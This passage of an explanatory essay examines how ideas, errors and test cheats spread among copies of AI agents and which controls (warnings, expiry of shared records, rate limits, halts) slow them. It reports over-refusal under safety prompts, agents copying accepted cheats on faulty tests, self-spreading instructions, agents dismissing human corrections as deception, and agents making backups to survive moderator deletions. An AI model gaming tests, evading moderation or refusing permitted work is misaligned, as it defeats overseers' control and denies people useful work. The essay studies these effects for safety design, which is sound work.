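*The Interaction Tax* reports that different models reached a consensus as soon as they read each other's work. On open-ended tasks, the first exchange made solutions worse 57% of the time, though working independently beforehand reduced the problem. But critique raised the success rate from 0% to between 47% and 73% on knapsack problems, which ask for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Contact seems to help most when copies can check what they read, because they can then reject errors.

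Warnings can lower adoption. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short warning made agents almost immune to self-spreading ideas, and it kept working when the researchers evolved new messages to defeat it. Warned agents also often persuaded the sender to delete the idea from its instructions. The warning therefore lowers R in two ways, because warned agents rarely adopt the idea and the senders they persuade stop spreading it. But the warning described self-spreading ideas, so it may not work against ordinary mistakes, which contain no request to pass them on.

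In Vaid's teams, specific information reduced copying more than general caution did. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, GPT-4.1 copied an accepted cheat 44% of the time instead of 86%, and GPT-5.6 Luna 81% instead of 95%. A header marking the record as for information only lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 86% to 80%.

General suspicion can also interfere with useful work. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, one of which received an instruction that would lead to an explosion if the group carried it out. The researchers compared adding safety instructions to every agent's prompt with planting a "vaccine", a false memory of having handled a different malicious request safely. Each defence had a passive version, which only refused, and an active version, which also tried to stop the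 instruction from spreading. The researchers also measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents safer on average but much less cooperative. In the most extreme case, the share of harmless requests that one version of GPT-4o accepted fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. With GPT-3.5, the instructions made explosions more common. The vaccines avoided the drop in cooperation, perhaps because an example shows more precisely what to refuse. However, the study tested one kind of attack on models no newer than GPT-4o, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together.

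Training can build resistance into a model, but it may also make the model refuse too much. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not evolve even a harmless self-spreading instruction that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would accept, because the model rejected self-replication itself. Such a model might also refuse to forward a useful warning that every reader is meant to pass on.

Scepticism has another drawback, because a group sometimes needs to believe one dissenter. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision where the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option and the facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one. With most of the models tested, the group chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 reached about 85%. Making such agents more suspicious of unusual reports could protect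 them from a liar, but it could also make them ignore an agent that knows better.

### Different models and more randomness

Mixing models can lower adoption, but it doesn't keep their judgments independent once they exchange messages. In *The Interaction Tax*, different models reached consensus immediately. When Chen and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the same group structures still produced the most and the least variety. A mixed group in which every agent reads every message may therefore lose the differences that mixing was meant to provide.

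Making output more random does even less to slow a loop. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern at low, medium and fairly high randomness. Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, including extreme randomness, and none reliably broadened a conversation while keeping it coherent.

Random errors can occasionally help. When Huang and colleagues added mistakes to the messages in a debating system, its performance at evaluating texts rose by as much as 12.1%. With the newer model, GPT-4o, the largest gain was only 4.2%. Across all six systems, faulty agents reduced performance at writing code by 22.6%. A mistake may make other agents recheck an answer they would have accepted, but only if they can recognise the mistake.

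### Shorter-lived traces

Deleting old entries from a shared record limits how many copies read them, much as evaporation limits how many ants follow a trail. Suppose two more copies read an entry every hour. If software deletes the entry after four hours instead of ten, it has eight readers instead of 20. R falls by 60%, as it would if the operator cut 60% of the links.

An expiry date fails if copies of the model keep reposting the entry, because each repost resets the date. Every repost therefore has to keep the original claim's expiry date. That is easy for a duplicated file but hard for a claim that each agent rewrites in its own words.

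Starting a fresh context removes the traces a copy carries, and in Vaid's experiments it removed most of the carry-over from an earlier cheat. But a copy's notes can still influence it, depending on what they contain and where the software puts them. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied chains of agents whose contexts were wiped between meetings, so an idea could survive only in files. Agents that saved the idea in the file that the software adds to their standing instructions passed it to the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved it elsewhere passed it on only 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought it up.

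Each agent would have to meet two others at the 55% rate, or six at the 17% rate, for R to exceed 1. Stopping agents from editing their own standing instructions might slow the loop effectively with few drawbacks. The comparison doesn't prove this, because agents that chose the less prominent file may also have found the idea less convincing.

The AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies work together in public, shows the drawbacks of forgetting. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how each agent saves notes after 40 actions and condenses them when they get too long. Agents sometimes repeat work because a handover left something out. The condensed notes tend to keep conclusions but omit the doubts about them, so a later reader mistakes a guess for a settled fact.

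The Village agents once spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When humans told them that it didn't exist, the agents took this as an attempt to deceive them, and in a history they wrote later, they praised the group for trusting its own experience. A good expiry rule would delete unsupported claims like theirs early and keep the evidence behind other claims. If failures are deleted altogether, other copies may repeat them. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from a shared record stops agents from copying them.

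### Hard limits on activity

Budgets, rate limits and automatic halts cap what a group of copies can do even if every copy would otherwise continue, much as the refractory period limits how soon a heart cell can fire again.

A rate limit gives people more time to react but doesn't reduce R by itself. If the number of affected copies doubles every round, one affected copy becomes about 8,000 after 13 rounds. That takes a little over two hours if a round lasts ten minutes, and 13 hours if a rate limit stretches each round to an hour. The limit does lower R if entries also expire, because fewer copies read each entry before the software deletes it.

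Rate limits are most obviously useful when copies compete for something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, and the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests but accepted only 117 jobs. Limiting each program to one request a minute would have cut its requests by a factor of 1,800 and, with so few slots available, would probably have done the group little harm.

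A limit has to take effect before the loop has gone too far. In the AI Village, agents asked to think of tasks for human helpers settled on a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, they had praised and expanded each other's suggestions into a plan for time capsules around the world, with environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. An hourly review would have come too late, but having someone check the plan after a set number of messages could have worked.

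### Halting a market

There is little controlled evidence about automatic halts for groups of agents, but plenty about halts in stock markets. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell to about 9% below its previous close, then recovered much of the loss within about 20 minutes. The official report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission describes a loop between trading programs. A fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The program was set to sell at a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

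High-speed traders bought some of these contracts and then resold them to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster, although it didn't mean that more investors wanted to buy. Economists still disagree about how much this program contributed to the crash.

An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused futures trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. This suggests that a very short halt can be enough when programs respond to one another within fractions of a second, though a single case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. The pause applied only to the futures. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a cent. The market-wide circuit breaker never took effect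 because it required a fall of at least 10%.

The main objection to circuit breakers is that an approaching halt can hasten selling. Investors who fear they won't be able to sell later have a reason to sell now, which pushes the price towards the threshold. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed with a mathematical model how this "magnet effect" could make a halt more likely. China's experience in January 2016 seemed to confirm it. A new rule there paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices reached the 7% threshold about a minute after the pause ended, and the authorities suspended the rule after four days.

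The effect isn't inevitable. In March 2020, US shares fell by 7% on four days, triggering a 15-minute halt each time, but they never reached the next threshold, at 13%. The wider gap between thresholds may have helped, because sellers had less reason to fear that another halt was imminent, though the two markets also differed in many other ways.

Agents can also anticipate a brake. On DSEWiki, they made backup copies that would survive a moderator's deletions. Agents that can see a limit approaching might likewise rush to finish their work or save it elsewhere. An operator could hide the exact limit, but that would make it harder for agents to plan legitimate work around it.

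### What sharing is worth

Cutting every link between agents could make them less productive, as Anthropic's search for software flaws suggests. A group of 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum, checked one another's findings and found 266 flaws. Agents that worked independently on assigned sections of the same projects found 21. The group used about four times as many tokens, so it found roughly three times as many flaws per token.

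Much of this advantage may have come from the group's freedom to choose where to search. About half of the flaws it found were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents, and inside those directories the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The experiment had no group with the same freedom but no forum, so it's unclear how much the forum contributed. Still, the group's agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results.

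Reducing contact between copies can affect good and bad ideas alike. Suppose again that there are 10,000 copies, with 20 random readers per trace and one active round per affected copy. Of the readers who encounter each idea, 8% adopt a harmful shortcut, 40% adopt an obviously useful discovery, and only 9% adopt an equally useful but unfamiliar discovery. The table shows what happens when the operator halves the number of readers per trace.

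| What spreads | With 20 readers per trace | With 10 readers per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful shortcut | R = 1.6, about 6,400 copies if it takes off | R = 0.8, five copies on average |
| Obvious discovery | R = 8, reaches half the group in five rounds | R = 4, reaches half the group in seven rounds |
| Unfamiliar discovery | R = 1.8, about 7,300 copies if it takes off | R = 0.9, ten copies on average |

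Halving the number of readers stops the shortcut and delays the obvious discovery by two rounds, which may be worthwhile. But it also stops the unfamiliar discovery, because readers are almost equally likely to adopt that discovery or the shortcut.

A check on the content can separate the shortcut from the discoveries. Vaid suggests that a system should label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Suppose that such a check, with 20 readers per trace, prevents 60% of adoptions of the shortcut but only 5% of adoptions of the discoveries. R then falls to 0.64 for the shortcut but is still 7.6 and 1.71 for the discoveries, so both discoveries can still spread. Someone has to write and run the tests, and how much they help depends on whether they catch errors that the copies would miss. Open-ended work such as a research proposal rarely has such a test, so an operator may have to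 limit contact between copies and accept that some good ideas will spread slowly or die out.
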